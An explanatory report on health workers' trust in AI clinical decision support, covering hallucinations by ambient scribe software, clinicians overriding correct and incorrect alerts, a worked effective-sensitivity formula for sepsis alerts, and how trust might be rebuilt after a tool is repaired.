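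Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, found that health workers across 27 studies commonly wanted transparent, consistent and accurate systems, along with training and the freedom to make their own decisions. More than half of the studies relied on interviews and similar methods, which can show what health workers want but not whether providing it would improve their decisions.

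*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial at a health service on Australia's Gold Coast, in which 100 outpatient clinicians could use software that listened to consultations and drafted the notes. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, medications and blood pressure readings. A fifth of the clinicians who had seen hallucinations said they were frequent.

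Despite this, 88% said the software produced a good note and 84% said it made them more efficient. Some clinicians accepted the errors as long as someone reviewed every note, but others found them a serious barrier to using the software. One doctor could not remember whether something in a draft had really happened, and complained that double-checking "could take just as long" as writing the note.

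The doctor's complaint suggests that the same error rate can be tolerable for one user and not for another, depending on how well each remembers the appointment. One of her colleagues was more worried that doctors would eventually get used to the software and stop checking it.

Doctors also say they would not let AI overrule them. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found that in 18 studies, 64% to 86% of respondents said physicians who disagreed with AI would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. But this protects patients only if doctors already have an opinion of their own, and it may lead them to dismiss good advice when the AI is right.

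### Two routes to an unsafe decision

An unsafe decision can come from acting on a wrong output or from ignoring a right one. Mrs Hale's doctor might withhold a drug because of the invented stroke, or her nurse might dismiss a correct sepsis alert. Telling staff to be more sceptical could prevent the first mistake but make the second more likely.

Festor and colleagues studied how intensive care doctors responded to safe and unsafe AI recommendations in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor treated six patients, and four of the six AI recommendations were safe. The doctors said they would stop the AI from automatically giving its recommended dose for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

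At those rates, if a tool made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, doctors would stop about 276 safe recommendations and let eight or nine unsafe ones through. Stopping a safe dose does not necessarily harm the patient, since the doctor may choose another safe one. The doctors may have caught more unsafe doses than they would on a real ward, because the researchers made those doses extreme, put the doctors under no time pressure and told them that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients in real time.

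For alerts, the cost of ignoring correct outputs is easy to calculate:

Effective sensitivity = sensitivity × (1 − share of correct alerts that staff dismiss)

If a sepsis tool has 80% sensitivity and staff dismiss 60% of its correct alerts, its effective sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.40, or 32%. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, the tool misses 20 and staff dismiss the alerts for another 48, so they act on alerts for only 32.

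If a vendor raised the tool's sensitivity to 90% and staff behaved the same way, effective sensitivity would rise only to 36%. If the hospital instead halved the share of correct alerts that staff dismiss, effective sensitivity would reach 56% with the original software. Even making the software less sensitive might help. If a higher threshold cut sensitivity to 70% but removed many false alarms, more patients would benefit as long as staff then dismissed fewer than 54% of the correct alerts.

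The formula needs the share of correct alerts that staff dismiss, which hospitals rarely know, and the overall override rate is a poor substitute. Using Leuven's overall rate of 88.2%, a tool with 80% sensitivity would seem to have an effective sensitivity of 9%. Using the estimated 19% to 32% of valid warnings that doctors there dismissed, it would be 54% to 65%. The formula also assumes that nobody would otherwise have noticed the patients whose alerts staff dismiss. A nurse may dismiss an alert because the patient is already receiving treatment, and this does the patient no harm.

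There is less evidence of harm than of mistakes. Acting on wrong outputs has led to unnecessary treatment, for example when clinicians accepted false readings of heart tracings. The Leuven study found 88 overridden alerts after which the patient was actually on two blood thinners. Pharmacists intervened and doctors accepted all 88 recommendations, so these were near misses at a hospital with a second check. Van De Sijpe and colleagues did not report whether any patient bled.

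Festor and colleagues also mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened patients' outcomes in real use. This is more direct evidence that decision support can do harm, but we cannot tell from a worse average outcome whether clinicians acted on wrong alerts, ignored correct ones or neglected other patients while they responded. A hospital would have to record whether each alert was correct, what the clinician did next and what happened to the patient to distinguish between these explanations.

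### How trust might recover

Users may not regain trust in a tool as soon as it improves. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments by Rittenberg and others in which people's trust sometimes fell even as an automated system became more reliable, and was hard to rebuild after they had used a poor one. In other experiments they cite, trust grew as people repeatedly received accurate advice.

Their own study gives only weak evidence that trust recovers. In the series with the time limit, average trust was 3.5 at the first wrong recommendation and 4.3 at the last case, but the cases differed, so participants may have found the last recommendation more convincing. When the AI gave a correct recommendation again at the seventeenth case, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it, so its earlier errors had not led most of them to reject every recommendation.

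Practical changes can increase clinicians' reliance on a tool. Clinicians at Penda's clinics in Kenya resolved more red warnings after technical repairs, coaching and feedback. The changes happened at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered most, and resolving more warnings does not prove that clinicians trusted the tool more.

A hospital should repair a tool before it tries to restore trust in it. If Leuven narrowed the time window for blood thinner warnings, it could tell doctors what had changed and show them how many of the new warnings had led to a different prescription. Doctors who were only reassured that the old warnings were important would still find that they could safely ignore most of them. Clinicians may not welcome persuasion either. In interviews by Darla and colleagues, eight of 11 preferred a version of an alert that did not mention growing acceptance of AI.
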